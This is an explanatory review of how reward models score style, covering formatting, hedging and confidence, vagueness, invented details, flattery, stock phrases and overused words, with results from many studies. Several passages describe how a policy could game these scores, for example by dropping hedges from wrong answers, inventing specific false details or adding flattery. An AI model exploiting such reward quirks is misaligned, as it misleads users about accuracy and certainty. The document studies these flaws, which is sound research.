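| Affirming a belief in a conspiracy theory | +2.37 |
| Questions about the model's consciousness | +2.31 |
| Medical advice | +1.09 |
| How-to guides | +0.25 |
| High-school maths | −1.42 |
| Python debugging | −2.20 |
| Workplace emails | −3.68 |

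The average across all 20 topics is only +0.07. As with lists, a test on an even mixture of prompts would have shown almost no effect, even though the effect is large on many topics. Wang and colleagues found the preference mostly in conversational requests for plain text, though not in all of them. The cause is unknown.

This quirk may never affect an assistant's writing, because a policy that never produces triple spaces can't earn points for them. It matters more as evidence about reward models. If a leading model can acquire a strong preference that no reader shares, we can't assume that reward models match human taste even on features that look reasonable.

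### Headers and tables

The studies that tested bold text and lists separately did not test headers or tables separately. Wang and colleagues used headers only to check their search method. They artificially raised or lowered the scores of responses containing headers and checked whether the search detected the change. The structured answers in the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues may include some headers, because the rewriter was told only to make the answer more structured. The published example is a numbered list.

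RM-Bench comes closer to isolating the effect of formatting, because one of the comparisons in its Hard score is between a detailed plain-text answer and a detailed Markdown answer, so length should matter much less. However, as *Patterning in Practice* explains, the Hard score averages this comparison with two others in which the answers also differ in length, and even the comparison between detailed answers tests headers, lists and bold text together.

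Sun and colleagues made 500 pairs of answers with the same words, one with Markdown and one without. They ran these through reward models and used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many distinct features. The features that responded most consistently to Markdown included ones for heading markers, list markers, bold text and code blocks. Switching off ten of the formatting features together changed which answers scored higher. Reward models therefore detect headers and use formatting in their scores, but this is only indirect evidence about the effect of headers, because it doesn't show whether a header on its own raises or lowers a score.

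The missing experiment would be easy to run for headers, since a researcher would only have to delete the hash marks that create them in Markdown. Tables are harder to test because turning one into prose requires writing new sentences.

### When formatting reverses a verdict

A bonus for formatting is most harmful when it makes a worse answer win. Zhang and colleagues give two examples in which GPT-4 preferred answer B to answer A, but switched to A after they formatted it.

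In the first, a user asks how long a shadow a 60-metre building casts when the sun is 22° above the horizon. Both answers give 148.51 metres, but B sets out the working more formally. Adding bold text to A made it win. This is a mild case, because B contains raw typesetting code that is hard to read unless the screen converts it into equations, and many readers would have chosen A even without the bold text.

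The second question asks what the last word spoken at the end of the world will be. Answer B discusses the Book of Revelation and Dostoevsky, while A imagines five scenarios. GPT-4 switched its preference from B to A when A was given a numbered list and bold text. The formatted version in the paper also omits a sentence from the first scenario, so formatting was not the only change.

Shinoda and colleagues give a more serious example, in which the higher-scoring answer is false. A user asks why leaves change colour in autumn. One answer correctly explains in two plain sentences that the plants stop producing chlorophyll, which lets other pigments show. The other is longer, has several phrases in bold, and claims that scientists recently discovered an "autumn hormone" that turns leaves red and purple. FsfairX scored the false answer −3.0312 and the correct one −3.0468.

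The gap is only 0.0156, which implies a 50.4% chance that a person would prefer the false answer. If FsfairX ran in bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, that is the smallest possible difference between two scores of this size. Best-of-n sampling with just these two answers would still return the false one.

Shinoda and colleagues attribute the result to formatting, including length. Bold text probably helped, since FsfairX preferred it in 96% of the pairs in the 2024 test. But the false answer also gives more detail and appeals to scientific research, and the gap is so small that any one of these could have decided the outcome. A cleaner test would score the same false answer with and without the bold text. What the example suggests about accuracy is at least as worrying, because any credit the correct answer received for being true was too small to put it ahead.

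## How reward models score confidence, hedging and vagueness

Reward models tend to lower an answer's score when it expresses doubt, even when the answer is wrong and the doubt would be a useful warning. Training a policy on such scores encourages it to sound sure of everything. Vagueness is a separate problem. A hedge casts doubt on a particular claim, while a vague answer can sound completely confident because it makes few claims that anyone could check.

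### Direct and hedged answers

Fein and colleagues tested whether five reward models rank answers in the ideal order (correct, hedged correct, hedged wrong, wrong). They used about 27,000 questions from the benchmarks GSM8K-MC (school maths), MMLU (academic subjects), PlausibleQA (factual questions with believable wrong options) and BigBench (mixed reasoning tasks). The direct version of an answer began "The answer is", and the hedged version began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is".

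The table averages results over the four benchmarks. Skywork-Llama-8B is the model whose scores for lists, emojis and triple spaces appeared earlier. The middle column comes from adding each model's published accuracy penalty to the last column.

| Reward model | Prefers hedged wrong answer to direct wrong answer | Prefers direct correct answer to direct wrong answer | Prefers hedged correct answer to direct wrong answer |
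|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 5% | 59% | 28% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 5% | 73% | 46% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 13% | 76% | 53% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 26% | 75% | 52% |
| DeBERTa | 34% | 50% | 40% |

All five models usually scored the direct wrong answer higher than the hedged wrong answer. Hedging the correct answer also cut accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points, which left three of the five below the 50% expected from guessing. DeBERTa, a reward model from 2023, lost the least accuracy, but it could not distinguish correct answers from wrong ones even without hedging.

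Fein and colleagues also split the questions by whether each reward model scored the correct direct answer above the incorrect one. When a model scores the correct answer lower, it would be consistent for it to score that answer higher with a hedge than without. Skywork-Llama-8B still scored the direct version higher in 87% to 100% of these cases, depending on the benchmark, and its penalty for hedging hardly depended on whether it had ranked the direct answers correctly.

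AllenAI-Llama-8B did much better on PlausibleQA. It preferred the direct version of the correct answer on 85% of the questions it got right, but on only 24% of those it got wrong. It also preferred the hedged wrong answer to the direct one in 63% of pairs, the only result above 50% among the 20 combinations of model and benchmark. A reward model can therefore learn to favour hedged answers when it is likely to be wrong, although the same model chose the direct wrong answer in 94% of pairs on school maths.

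These answers were very short, and each expressed doubt in a single phrase. One hedge per sentence is realistic, since *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) reports that language models mostly use about one per sentence even when not instructed to. But an assistant often hedges one claim in an answer of several paragraphs, and the penalty there may be smaller than in a one-line answer that is mostly hedge.

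### Stated confidence

In their other test of confidence, Fein and colleagues labelled each answer "confidence: low", "confidence: medium" or "confidence: high". They recorded which label earned the correct answer the highest score, and whether the reward model had identified that answer as correct without labels. A well-calibrated reward model would give the highest score to the high-confidence label on questions where it can identify the correct answer, and to a lower-confidence label on the rest.

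They measured this with the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Reward model | Correlation between preferred confidence and correctness |
|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.35 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.27 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.18 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.07 |
| DeBERTa | 0.00 |

Skywork-Llama-8B had the highest correlation even though it was one of the two models that penalised hedges most. Both can be true because the correlation measures whether a model's preference varies with correctness, not how strongly it favours confidence overall. Its scores apparently reflect some information about which questions it can answer, but rarely enough to outweigh its penalty for hedging.

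The test adapts one from *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024). They took pairs of answers from RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, and added a random confidence rating to each answer, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). A prompt explained the scale. When two copies of the same answer differed only in the rating, ArmoRM and a DPO-trained model, Tulu-2-DPO-7B, consistently gave the copy with the higher rating a better score, for both the benchmark's good answers and its bad ones. Giving the good answer a low rating and the bad answer a high one made both models score the bad answer above the good one much more often.

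Fein and colleagues used words instead of numbers because they found that some reward models favour particular numbers. That might explain a little of Leng and colleagues' earlier result, but they drew each rating at random from a range, so a bias toward one number is unlikely to account for the whole pattern.

Leng and colleagues also trained a Llama 3 8B policy against an ordinary reward model, with a request for a confidence rating in a quarter of the single-turn prompts. They tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. When the policy answered without reasoning first, its accuracy rose from 41% to 44%, but the average gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy grew from 46 to 55 percentage points. If the policy was overconfident at every level of confidence, these figures imply that its average stated confidence rose from about 87% to about 99%.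 By the same calculation, training without the rating requests would have raised it only to about 89%. The reward model's preference seems to have had more effect when the training prompts included requests for a rating.

### Human raters and plain statements

The preference for confidence could come from people. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) used hidden instructions to make language models answer either cautiously or authoritatively. Crowdworkers marked factual errors in the answers, and the researchers checked a sample of 300 themselves. The crowdworkers missed more errors in assertive answers. They also reported more errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer errors in the cautious answers, apparently because those were shorter and made fewer claims.

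Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68. This doesn't show that assertive wording raised the quality ratings, since a model may write more assertively when it has a better answer. The raters' mistakes in counting errors are stronger evidence that tone influences judgement, although the researchers knew what they were looking for when they made their own counts. A reward model trained on labels from raters like these could learn to favour confident errors.

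In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) examined how often hedges and emphatic expressions of certainty appeared in the training data of the DeBERTa reward model. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of the chosen texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones. Emphatic expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in the rejected texts, so the data showed a slight preference against hedging but none for emphatic certainty.

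The reward model's scores followed the same order, with much larger gaps. On questions about capital cities, plain statements averaged 4.03 points, emphatic ones such as "I'm certain it's" averaged 0.82, and hedged ones averaged −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between plain and hedged implies that people would choose the plain version 99.7% of the time, but in the training data, hedged texts won only about 9% less often than plain ones.

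The comparison is slightly unfair because a hedge is a small part of most training texts but a large part of an answer about a capital city. The penalty also depends on the questions and the wording. The same model, DeBERTa, scored the hedged wrong answer higher in 34% of pairs in the test by Fein and colleagues, so it was far from rejecting nearly all hedges there.

Preferring plain statements still means preferring confidence, because readers treat plain statements as confident. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the openings of answers to hard trivia questions. Participants chose to rely on the answer about 90% of the time when the opening was plain or emphatic, and to look up the answer instead about 90% of the time when it was hedged.

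### When a penalty on hedging is justified

Zhou and colleagues used a game to test how needless hedging and false confidence affect people's reliance on an assistant. Participants saw a fictional assistant's answers to 50 questions about capital cities and decided whether to rely on each answer or look it up. Relying on a correct answer earned one point, relying on a wrong answer lost one, and looking it up earned nothing. In one version, the assistant hedged five correct answers during the first 20 rounds. Participants averaged 66% in the rounds with misleading signals and 98% in later rounds, when hedges again marked wrong answers. In another version, the assistant was emphatic about five wrong answers. Participants averaged 76% at first and recovered only to 86% later. Unnecessary hedging did more immediate harm to how well people used the assistant, but false confidence had a more lasting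 effect.

The scoring in this game also suggests a rule for when to be direct. Suppose an answer is true with probability $p$, and relying on a wrong answer costs $k$ points. If readers rely on direct answers and look up hedged ones, a direct answer earns $p - k(1-p)$ points on average and a hedged one earns nothing. The direct answer is better when

$$p > \frac{k}{k+1}.$$

In the game, where a wrong answer loses one point, the threshold is 50%. For a question about the dose of a drug, where a mistake might do nine times as much harm as a correct answer does good, it is 90%. A reward model should therefore penalise hedging when confidence is above the threshold and reward it when confidence is below. If it subtracts a similar amount for every hedge, it wrongly penalises the hedges below the threshold.

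A stronger argument for a general penalty is that hedged answers are more often wrong. Zhou and colleagues asked nine chat models to express their certainty while answering multiple-choice questions. The models were correct in 53% of the answers that expressed certainty and 32% of those that expressed doubt, compared with 25% for guessing. A reward model that can't check the facts will therefore make better predictions if it treats a hedge as a sign that the answer may be wrong.

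Treating the absence of a hedge as a sign of correctness works for ranking existing answers, but not for training. A policy can raise its score by removing the hedge from a wrong answer without correcting it, which leaves the reader worse off. As more policies learn to do this, the absence of a hedge also becomes a less reliable sign of correctness.

Models can also game the scores by hedging. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) trains models to caption images using a judge that compares the claims in different captions. A policy could avoid the judge's penalties by hedging everything, so the method allows each caption a number of hedges based on its length and multiplies the reward by $e^{-0.1}$ for each one over the limit. Two extra hedges reduce the reward by 18%, and five reduce it by 39%. But the rule counts words such as "possibly" and "appears", so it can't distinguish hedging out of caution from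 an honest description of a blurred photograph.

Penalising hedges seems justified when a reward model has good evidence that the answer is correct, or when a policy hedges so much that its answers contain little information. The results from Fein and colleagues fit neither case, since most of the reward models penalised hedges heavily on questions they got wrong. Fein and colleagues also reduced the penalty by editing the reward models' internal representations, with little effect on their general accuracy.

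### Caveats that raise the score

Some kinds of caution raise an answer's score. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to propose reasons why a reward model had scored one answer above another. They tested each proposed feature by having another language model add it to the lower-scoring answer and remove it from the higher-scoring one. The evidence for a feature was strongest when both edits changed the score in the expected direction.

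From 50 pairs of answers scored by RM-Mistral-7B, the researchers identified six preferences that a policy might exploit, including one for more definite wording and one for precise statements of uncertainty. In their illustration, a user says that an updated model should reach about 70% accuracy, varying by about two percentage points between runs, and asks what to expect. The plain answer is that the user can expect around 70%. The definite version changes "can expect" to "should expect". The version with precise uncertainty adds that there is "roughly 80–90% confidence" that performance will stay close to the estimate.

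The user gave no figure of 80% to 90%, so the number in this caveat is unsupported. The caveat may also sound like an expert wrote it, whereas "I'm not entirely sure" sounds like someone who doesn't know. If the reward model has learned these associations, its preference for numerical caveats is consistent with its preference for definite wording. Fifty pairs are enough to suggest that these preferences exist, but not to show how common they are.

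Wang and colleagues found that Skywork-Llama-8B also rewards some disclaimers. When users asked for an opinion on politics, it gave higher scores to answers that opened "As an AI, I provide objective analysis without personal or political bias", although the LLM judge preferred answers without this opening. In conversations about conspiracy theories, it gave higher scores to answers that suggested seeing a mental health professional. Neither disclaimer casts doubt on the rest of the answer, and the political one makes the answer sound more authoritative.

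### Vague answers

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested vagueness on 100 questions about research in natural language processing. A language model rewrote each answer to touch on many aspects of the subject without explaining any of them. It then rewrote this vague version to explain the most relevant aspect in depth, at about the same length. The four reward models in the study scored the vague version higher in about 61% of pairs, and their preferences differed from the human majority's in more than half.

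The models agreed with the readers less often than a coin toss would have, but they may only have been unable to tell when breadth was replacing substance. If readers preferred the vague version in a fifth of the pairs, a model that picked it at random 61% of the time would disagree with them in 57% of pairs. The result therefore does not mean that the models had learned the opposite of what readers want.

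Three of the researchers were the raters in this test, because the questions needed specialist knowledge. They agreed with their own majority about 86% of the time, more than the raters of any other feature did, so random disagreement can't explain the result. But they had designed the test to treat vagueness as a fault and could probably recognise the vague version, so they may have been stricter than other specialists would be.

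The published example also suggests that formatting contributed. The question is about how researchers have studied the generation of clarifying questions. The specific answer is written in ordinary prose and discusses transformer models and training on ambiguous dialogues, while the vague one has eight labelled parts, including "Data Utilization" and "Ongoing Challenges". A reward model that scored structured answers higher would favour the vague answer even if it had no preference for vagueness.

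RM-Mistral-7B, the model that He and colleagues examined, also gave higher scores to answers that mentioned related matters the user hadn't asked about, such as adding in the accuracy example that one could also consider precision and recall. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague statements do well in training data because they are hard to prove false. A rater who finds no errors in a vague answer may not notice that it makes few claims that could be wrong.

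### Invented details

A reward model can also favour an answer for being specific when the details are false. Wang and colleagues used questions about plausible events that never happened. Their search program found that Skywork-Llama-8B rewarded answers that briefly quoted a named official or agency without citing a source. The researchers then tested a broader feature they had written themselves. Adding specific, subtly false details about the event raised the score by an average of 2.52 points (±0.51). A gap of that size implies that 93% of people would prefer the invented version, but the LLM judge preferred it in only 16% of pairs.

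A reward model that scored answers on how thorough they looked, regardless of accuracy, would prefer the vague answer in one test and the invented details in the other. In the vagueness test, both versions answered a real question, and the vague one covered more topics. In the other test, the event was fictitious, so an honest answer had to say that there was no record of it, or at least couldn't say much about it, while an answer with invented details looked more complete.

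The penalty on hedging may also have contributed to the 2.52 points. A rewriter that adds convincing details about a fictitious event may have to remove or weaken an admission that the event is unfamiliar, so the score may reflect that change as well as the added details. Scoring four answers to the same question would help separate the effects: a confident invention, the same invention with a hedge, confident generalities, and a plain statement that no such event is on record.

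The two studies also used different reward models. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested models trained on an earlier collection of Skywork's preference data, while Wang and colleagues tested a model from the newer V2 series. Perhaps the older models rewarded vagueness and the newer one doesn't.

### Flattering and enthusiastic tone

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested flattery as a matter of tone by generating 100 questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. They compared neutral answers with versions that validated the user's perspective and echoed their language. People preferred the agreeable version in about half of the pairs. The reward models chose it about as often as people did or somewhat less, while the three LLM judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose it in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs.

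The reward models matched people on average, but they disagreed with the human majority in 40.6% of pairs, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. Some of this reflects disagreement among the raters, who sided with their own majority about 74% of the time. The LLM judges' much stronger preference is a concern for developers who use such judges to label preference pairs, because a reward model trained on those labels could learn to reward flattery that most readers don't prefer.

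Individual reward models favour some kinds of flattery. He and colleagues found that RM-Mistral-7B rewards friendly, validating language. Skywork-Llama-8B gave higher scores to answers that told believers in a conspiracy theory that their vigilance showed responsible scepticism, although the LLM judge preferred answers without the compliment. The same model penalises exclamation marks and openings such as "Sure", so a general preference for enthusiasm probably doesn't explain the higher scores.

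## How reward models score stock phrases, jargon and favoured words

Skywork-Llama-8B usually lowers an answer's score for an exclamation mark, but it adds about 0.9 points when an answer to a coding question ends with "Hope this helps!". A reward model can therefore favour a particular phrase even when it penalises the general style. The evidence for such preferences is good for a few phrases, weaker for single words such as "delve", and apparently absent for the em dash.

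### Stock phrases in Skywork-Llama-8B

Wang and colleagues ran an automated search for features that the reward model favours and the LLM judge doesn't. The search produced 17 candidates, including "Hope this helps!" The table shows six candidates that concern wording, with results averaged over the three rewriters.

| Wording | Type of request | Change in score | Judge preferred it | Passed for reward model | Passed for judge |
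|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hope this helps!" at the end | Python debugging | +0.92 | 50% | yes | no |
| Opening that declares objectivity "as an AI" | Political opinions | +1.27 | 39% | yes | yes |
| Claim to "continuously learn" | The model's consciousness | +0.79 | 12% | yes | yes |
| Technical terms explained in brackets | The model's consciousness | +1.72 | 34% | yes | yes |
| Sentence on "what would change my view" | Political opinions | +2.26 | 45% | yes | no |
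| Vocabulary from cognitive psychology | The model's consciousness | +0.96 | 24% | no | yes |

The judge's rate for "Hope this helps!" was 50% with each of the three rewriters, which suggests that the judge rated nearly every pair a tie. The phrase therefore doesn't meet Wang and colleagues' definition of a bias, but it is clearly a bias by the indifference standard. A gap of 0.92 implies that 72% of people would prefer the answer with the phrase, and it's hard to believe that so many would care.

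The claim to learn continuously is a more serious fault because it is false in its ordinary sense. The answers came from open-weight models whose weights don't change as they talk to users. The judge rejected the claim in 88% of pairs. Its preference against the declaration of objectivity was weaker. Some readers may find that declaration reassuring, but it doesn't show that the answer is unbiased.

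### Jargon and polished language

The explanations in brackets often define terms that the user didn't ask about. In one published pair, the user asks for a short answer on whether the assistant has subjective experience. The rewritten reply adds "(e.g., statistical models and learned weights)" after "algorithms", and two more brackets.

The result for psychological vocabulary depended on which model did the rewriting. GPT-5 mini's versions gained 2.22 points, but Claude Haiku 4.5's gained only 0.42 and Grok 4.1 Fast's 0.24. A study that used only GPT-5 mini would have reported a strong preference for jargon, even though much of the gain may have come from other changes it made.

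Bharadwaj and colleagues tested how four reward models score jargon, using 100 ordinary questions from Chatbot Arena. The models chose the version with more jargon considerably more often than people did, and disagreed with the human majority in over half of the pairs. In the paper's example, the plain answer is "Exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure and body weight." The technical one says in part that physical activity "promotes adipocyte lipolysis for BMI normalization". Lipolysis is the breakdown of fat, so the technical answer names a mechanism that the plain one leaves out. A reward model could score it higher for the extra detail, though most readers would probably get less from it.

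The reward models' training data also slightly favoured jargon. When only one of two responses contained jargon, the labels favoured that response 54.4% of the time. A reward model could match that rate by adding just 0.18 points for jargon, and even this may overstate jargon's value, because the responses in those pairs also differed in other ways.

He and colleagues found a related preference in RM-Mistral-7B, which they call "polished prestige style". In their example about accuracy, the polished answer is "You may anticipate an accuracy level of approximately 70%", which is more formal than the plain answer but adds no information. They also found that the same reward model favours plain, direct answers. The two preferences could coexist if the model penalises digressions but rewards formal vocabulary within a direct answer.

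### "Delve" and other overused words

Assistants overuse certain words, of which "delve" is the best known. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, identified 21 such words in scientific abstracts and looked for the cause. The words were much rarer in Wikipedia, news text and older abstracts than in ChatGPT's writing, so ordinary training text didn't seem to explain the overuse. They also weren't especially common in any national variety of English, which counts against the theory that human labellers passed on their own dialect.

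They then used two versions of Llama 2 to measure how predictable human abstracts and ChatGPT's rewrites of them were. Under the base model, both were about equally predictable, with an entropy per word of 1.62 for the human text and 1.63 for ChatGPT's. Under the chat version, ChatGPT's text was more predictable, at 0.89 against 1.05. Fine-tuning or RLHF had apparently moved Llama towards ChatGPT's style, but this measure covers every word in the abstracts and can't isolate the 21 words.

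Their first test of readers was inconclusive. They asked 201 people in India to choose between abstracts with and without the overused words. When "delve" appeared in the first sentence, readers chose the other abstract about 58% of the time, perhaps because they already associated the word with AI. In the remaining pairs, readers chose the abstract with the overused words about 52% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance with so few ratings.

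A larger study followed. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave the first halves of 9,853 biomedical abstracts to Llama 3.2 3B in its base and instruction-tuned (Instruct) versions and had both continue the text. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 uses per million words in the base version to 51.4 in the Instruct version, and "underscore" from 4.3 to 124.9. They gave each word a score based on this increase,

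$$s(w) = \frac{1}{1000}\cdot 100\cdot\frac{f_{\text{Instruct}}(w) - f_{\text{Base}}(w)}{f_{\text{Base}}(w)},$$

where $f$ is the word's frequency, and added up the scores of all the words in a text. The Instruct version then wrote 500 abstracts on each of 50 topics. Juzek and Ward discarded any that contained notorious words such as "delve", and for 30 topics they paired a high-scoring abstract with a low-scoring one of about the same length.

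Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people, 90% of them in Africa, to resemble the workers AI companies often hire to label responses. After excluding careless participants, they had 4,039 ratings, of which 52.4% favoured the high-scoring abstract. They report this as a significant preference, but their main test treats every rating as independent, although there were only 30 pairs and each person rated up to 20. Their second analysis allows for differences between people and between pairs. Its published figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, which puts 52.4% only 1.5 standard errors above an even split, so the preference could be real, but chance could also explain the result.

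A single use of "nuanced", the word with the largest increase, adds 8.3 to an abstract's score, more than the average total of 7.2 for the high-scoring abstracts. But readers seemed, if anything, to dislike the word. They chose the high-scoring version only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", against 54.5% in the other pairs.

The comparison between Base and Instruct can't show which stage of training was responsible, because Instruct has also had supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. *The One-Word Census* (2026) separated the stages in OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model, by asking it about 200 times per stage to pick a word. The base version never chose "serendipity". The share rose to 14% after supervised fine-tuning, then fell to 7% after preference training with DPO and 2% after reinforcement learning. Choosing a single word is an artificial task,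 but the result shows why a word's rise between a base model and a finished assistant isn't enough evidence that human preferences caused it.

Neither of Juzek and Ward's studies scored its abstracts with a reward model. Scoring the 30 pairs with several reward models would take little compute and would show whether the models share the readers' slight preference or have a much stronger one. A reward model that matched the readers' 52.4% preference rate would give a whole abstract full of favoured words only 0.10 points more.

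### Typicality bias

The *Verbalized Sampling* paper (2025) offers a more general explanation, which it calls typicality bias. Raters tend to prefer familiar text, and a base model's probability for a response is a measure of how familiar it is. If $q(x,y)$ is the response's true quality and $\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$ is that probability, a reward model trained on such ratings would learn

$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x), \qquad \alpha > 0.$$

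Of two equally good responses, one that is twice as probable scores $0.69\alpha$ points higher. RLHF then adds to the effect. Suppose training maximises the reward minus a penalty of strength $\beta$ for drifting from the base model. The best policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta} = \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)^{1+\alpha/\beta}\, e^{q(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The exponent is greater than one, so common phrasings become more likely and rare ones less likely. If three equally good opening sentences have base probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, then with $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.1$ the exponent is 3, and the probabilities become 78%, 17% and 5%. In practice, the penalty is usually relative to a fine-tuned model, which changes the formula, but familiar text still gets extra weight.

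*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) summarises the evidence that annotators tend to favour the response to which base models assign a higher probability, even when both responses are equally correct. Collecting more labels wouldn't remove this bias, because a perfect estimate of the annotators' preferences would include it. But equally correct responses can still differ in clarity, and clear writing may also be more predictable. Length also matters, because each added word lowers the probability of the whole response, so a preference for probable responses would by itself favour short answers. A direct test on reward models would need to compare responses of similar length and quality.

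The evidence is mixed on which training stage narrows a model's phrasing. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved the variety of a model's answers and DPO reduced it, as typicality bias would predict. But in *The One-Word Census*, the share of OLMo's answers that matched the most common answer across models rose from 23% to 54% with supervised fine-tuning and changed little in later stages.

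Typicality bias also does not easily explain the words that Juzek and Ward studied. Raising probabilities to a power makes rare words rarer, and Llama's base version hardly ever wrote "nuanced". The theory better explains why an assistant settles on one of several common phrasings than why it starts using a word its base model seldom used.

### "Not X but Y" and the em dash

*Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) attributes the construction "not X but Y" partly to preference training, but acknowledges that this extrapolates from Juzek and Ward's work on single words. In *Not X, but When*, Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) tested the Mandarin equivalent, *bushi X, ershi Y*, directly. They collected answers containing it from five commercial models. They made one version of each answer that reversed the order to "Y, not X" and another that kept only Y. Five reward models then scored the versions.

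The table shows how often each reward model preferred the original version, excluding ties. It covers pairs in which a separate language model gave both versions the same score for general quality.

| Reward model | Original over "Y, not X" | Original over Y alone |
|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 78% | 68% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 73% | 69% |
| OffsetBias | 73% | 53% |
| ArmoRM | 55% | 69% |
| InternLM2-7B | 36% | 54% |

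Three of the five reward models clearly tended to score the original order higher. Each figure comes from only 57 to 71 pairs before removing ties, so the first-column results for ArmoRM and InternLM2 are compatible with no preference. Reversing the order is the cleaner test because it keeps all the content, whereas deleting X can remove something the reader needs.

The "not X, but Y" construction is often useful. "The bottleneck is not the CPU, but disk I/O" helps a user who has just upgraded the CPU to no effect, but the contrast is pointless if nobody suspected the CPU. Peng and colleagues classified 307 uses and judged 46% necessary, 53% correct but unneeded, and 1% wrong. FsfairX, Skywork and OffsetBias still scored the original order higher in 68% to 77% of untied pairs where the contrast was unneeded. Across all five reward models, the average preference for that order was almost identical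 for necessary and unneeded uses.

Claude Sonnet 5.5, acting as an LLM judge, also favoured the construction about equally whether or not the context called for it. It described the contrast in a commentary on Lionel Messi's World Cup title as "slightly odd logically" but preferred it for its passion. GPT-6.1-sol had a much weaker preference for the construction. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had also labelled whether the context called for the construction, and two human annotators agreed on only 77 of 100 cases, so labelling errors may hide some sensitivity to context.

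The source of the preference is unclear. In two public preference datasets, the chosen responses contained the construction 15% and 27% more often than the rejected ones, but these differences disappeared after adjusting for length and the proportion of Chinese text. The construction was also very rare in both datasets.

In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) tested the related English phrase "rather than". They gave four Skywork reward models sentences from research papers with the "rather than" clause, without it, and, as a control, with an ordinary clause of about the same length in its place. They report that the models favour the construction.

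They suggest that comparing responses in pairs hides how annoying repetition becomes. Two of the researchers, reading without knowing the source, each found roughly one in ten uses of the contrast in 2026 papers annoying. The average paper contained eight uses, so by their estimate about half of the papers had at least one that annoyed a given reader. A rater who sees a single response may reasonably like the contrast and never learn how tiresome it becomes. The same could be true of "Hope this helps!", which becomes irritating when it ends every answer.

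No comparable reward-model test seems to exist for the em dash. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) argues that assistants picked it up from training on text formatted in Markdown. It also discusses two other explanations, that digitised nineteenth-century books contain many em dashes and that raters reward prose that "sounds smart". Only the rater explanation requires a preference in the reward model. The paper objects that this explanation wouldn't account for why em dashes persist when users tell a model to avoid formatting, while other marks of educated prose, such as semicolons, don't persist in the same way. A researcher could test the rater explanation by replacing each em dash with a comma, a colon or brackets and scoring every version with a reward model, since no single replacement suits all sentences.

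## How style preferences enter through the comparison data

In about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, 7.6% of the winning answers contained bold text, compared with 4.5% of the losing ones. A reward model fitted to those votes can predict them slightly better by giving bold text a higher score. Zhang and colleagues counted six such features in four collections of preference pairs. Most of the imbalances are small, but reward models trained on similar data often prefer one version of an answer nearly every time.

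### Counts in chosen and rejected answers

The table shows three of the four collections. AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares language models' answers with its own. Each cell gives the figure for chosen answers, then for rejected ones. Except for the word counts, the figures are percentages of answers with the feature.

| Dataset | Chatbot Arena | AlpacaEval | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
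| Labels from | people | GPT-4 | GPT-4 |
| Average words | 192 / 160 | 325 / 239 | 198 / 175 |
| Bold | 7.6 / 4.5 | 42.8 / 16.8 | 3.2 / 2.6 |
| List | 38.8 / 31.7 | 61.7 / 50.0 | 34.5 / 27.9 |
| Emoji | 0.7 / 0.6 | 2.0 / 1.4 | 1.1 / 1.0 |
| Exclamation mark | 18.5 / 15.8 | 23.3 / 21.8 | 22.5 / 24.0 |
| Link | 1.2 / 1.1 | 1.6 / 1.3 | 3.2 / 2.3 |
| Affirmative opening | 7.3 / 6.5 | 10.1 / 9.1 | 10.9 / 11.7 |

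Zhang and colleagues conclude that people and GPT-4 both like longer answers, bold text and lists, that GPT-4 usually likes them more, and that only GPT-4 likes emojis and links. The counts support this best for bold text, which in AlpacaEval was 2.5 times as common in chosen answers as in rejected ones. Lists were about 1.2 times as common in chosen answers in all three datasets, whether people or GPT-4 did the labelling. Emojis were 1.2 times as common in the answers people chose, which is between the two ratios for GPT-4 (1.4 and 1.1).

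Even the result for bold is confounded, because GPT-4 wrote one of the two answers in every AlpacaEval pair. If its answers contained more bold and were usually better than those of the 258 models it was compared with, bold would be more common among the winners even with a judge that ignored formatting. The deletion test, in which GPT-4 Turbo preferred the bold version of the same answer in 90% of pairs, is much better evidence that the model favors bold. To compare the model with people fairly, both would have to label the same pairs.

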